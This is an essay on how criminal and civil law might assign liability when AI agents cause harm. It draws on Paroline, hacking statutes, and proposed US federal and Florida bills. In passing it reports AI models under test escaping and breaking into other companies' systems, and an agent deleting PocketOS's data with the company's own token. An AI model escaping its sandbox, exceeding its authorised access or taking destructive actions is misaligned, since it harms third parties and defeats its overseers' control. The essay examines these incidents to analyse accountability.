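American criminal courts can order an offender to pay the victim compensation, called restitution. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court had to divide a victim's loss among thousands of people. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known as "Amy". She sought nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment, mostly because many strangers continued to view and share such images of her.

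Paroline's possession of the images was not a but-for cause of her losses, which would have been about the same without it. The Court thought it unacceptable to award her nothing, but also refused to charge him with the whole loss. By five votes to four, it held that he should pay an amount that fitted his relative role in causing her losses. As rough guides, trial judges could consider how many other offenders there were, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had helped to make or distribute them, but they were not to treat these factors as a formula.

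Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the statute required proof of individual losses that nobody could provide. Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the full amount, payable over time. In 2018, Congress partly replaced the ruling by setting a minimum of $3,000 in restitution for each such offender.

*Paroline* could be a model for restitution after an attack in which thousands of people knowingly lent their AI agents to a criminal group. Each person might have made no measurable difference to the damage. But the Court was interpreting one restitution statute, and it divided only the money owed. Paroline was fully guilty of possessing the images whether or not he had caused any particular part of Amy's losses.

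### Hacking without an intention to hack

In 2026, AI models under test broke into other companies' systems, as Stan reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026). A person who did this deliberately would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Three of its offences show why charging the people behind a model is harder:

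- Intentionally entering a computer without permission and obtaining information.
- Knowingly sending a program or command, and so intentionally causing damage without permission.
- Intentionally entering a computer without permission, and so causing damage recklessly or even without fault.

The third offence seems to cover carelessness about the damage, but someone must still have intended the unauthorised entry. Engineers who tell a model to attack a practice system intend it to enter a computer they have permission to attack. If the model escapes and attacks a stranger's computer, the engineers have no unlawful intention that a court could transfer to the new target. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 presents a similar obstacle, because the defendant must know that the access or other act is unauthorised.

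Roll Call reported that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which lawmakers wrote for human perpetrators. The intent requirement is one source of the liability gap Weil described.

Prosecutors who cannot prove knowledge directly can argue deliberate ignorance, which American courts can treat as knowledge if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. This would be difficult to prove after a model's first escape, but easier if a company's staff had seen the model break out, disabled the alerts and run it again in the same environment. Even then, a court would have to accept that such knowledge satisfied a statute that requires intentional access.

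The PocketOS deletion would be a weak hacking case for another reason. The agent used PocketOS's own token on PocketOS's own account, so it is unclear that anyone's access was unauthorised.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill and Florida's proposal

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, according to Hawley's press release on Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it.

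The Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out the bill's main terms. The bill would amend the federal hacking law and create civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

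The words "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" come from negligence law, so a developer could be convicted for a mistake it did not notice. The first condition would also exclude few developers of advanced models, since most know that their models can find and exploit security flaws. A conviction would then depend almost entirely on whether a jury thought the safeguards reasonable. Hawley had earlier described the plan as punishing "reckless design", which would require prosecutors to prove much more than negligence.

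Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a broader proposal on September 8. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* that it would cover an AI product's owner, its distributor and anyone who controls it, if the product plays a part in a crime. It would target companies with "practical control" over design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Florida's legislature cannot consider a bill before its regular session begins in March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session.

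Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation into Phoenix Ikner's use of ChatGPT. Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. A murder charge based on causation would face the argument that the gunman chose freely to shoot. A charge of aiding and abetting would avoid that argument, but existing law requires an intention to help, and a chatbot's helpful answer does not prove that anyone at OpenAI had that intention. The proposal would make the greatest difference if it treated the chatbot's participation as the company's own, without requiring proof that any employee was guilty.

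Congress is also considering a narrower approach. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026) describes a bill that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or be violent. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April. Because the bill names the prohibited conduct, a company can at least tell what it has to prevent.

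### Punishment without a culpable person

The main objection to broad criminal liability is that a conviction condemns the defendant, whereas an order to pay damages need not. H.L.A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the state should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. An engineer who followed good practice and could not have predicted an AI agent's attack had no such opportunity.

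When a machine does serious harm and nobody deserves the blame, people may still strongly want to punish someone. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) calls this mismatch a "retribution gap" and warns that people may look for a scapegoat. The Law Commission notes that some harms already lead to no criminal liability, so a gap in criminal liability is a defect only if it defeats the purposes of the law. Compensating victims is mainly a purpose of civil law. Ohm recommended strict civil liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury, which would compensate victims without calling anyone a criminal.

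Supporters of the new bills can answer that a rich company may treat damages as a business expense, while its executives would take prison seriously. This is a good reason to prosecute executives who knew of a danger and ignored it, but a weaker reason to imprison those who were merely careless. The Model Penal Code punishes negligence mainly when it kills someone.

Courts have not always required a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. His fine was only $250. That authority resembles Florida's "practical control". In *R v Hughes* (2013), an unlicensed, uninsured driver was driving faultlessly when another motorist swerved into him and died. The UK Supreme Court held that Hughes's mere presence on the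 road had not "caused" the death, although the offence of causing death while unlicensed or uninsured did not mention careless driving.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the dispute by punishing dangerous conduct whether or not harm follows. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a business commits an offence if it exposes the public to risks it could reasonably have prevented, and prosecutors do not have to prove that those risks injured anyone. A similar offence could cover running an agent outside a required sandbox, or restarting one after a known break-in without fixing the fault. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company did, but not what the agent would otherwise have done.
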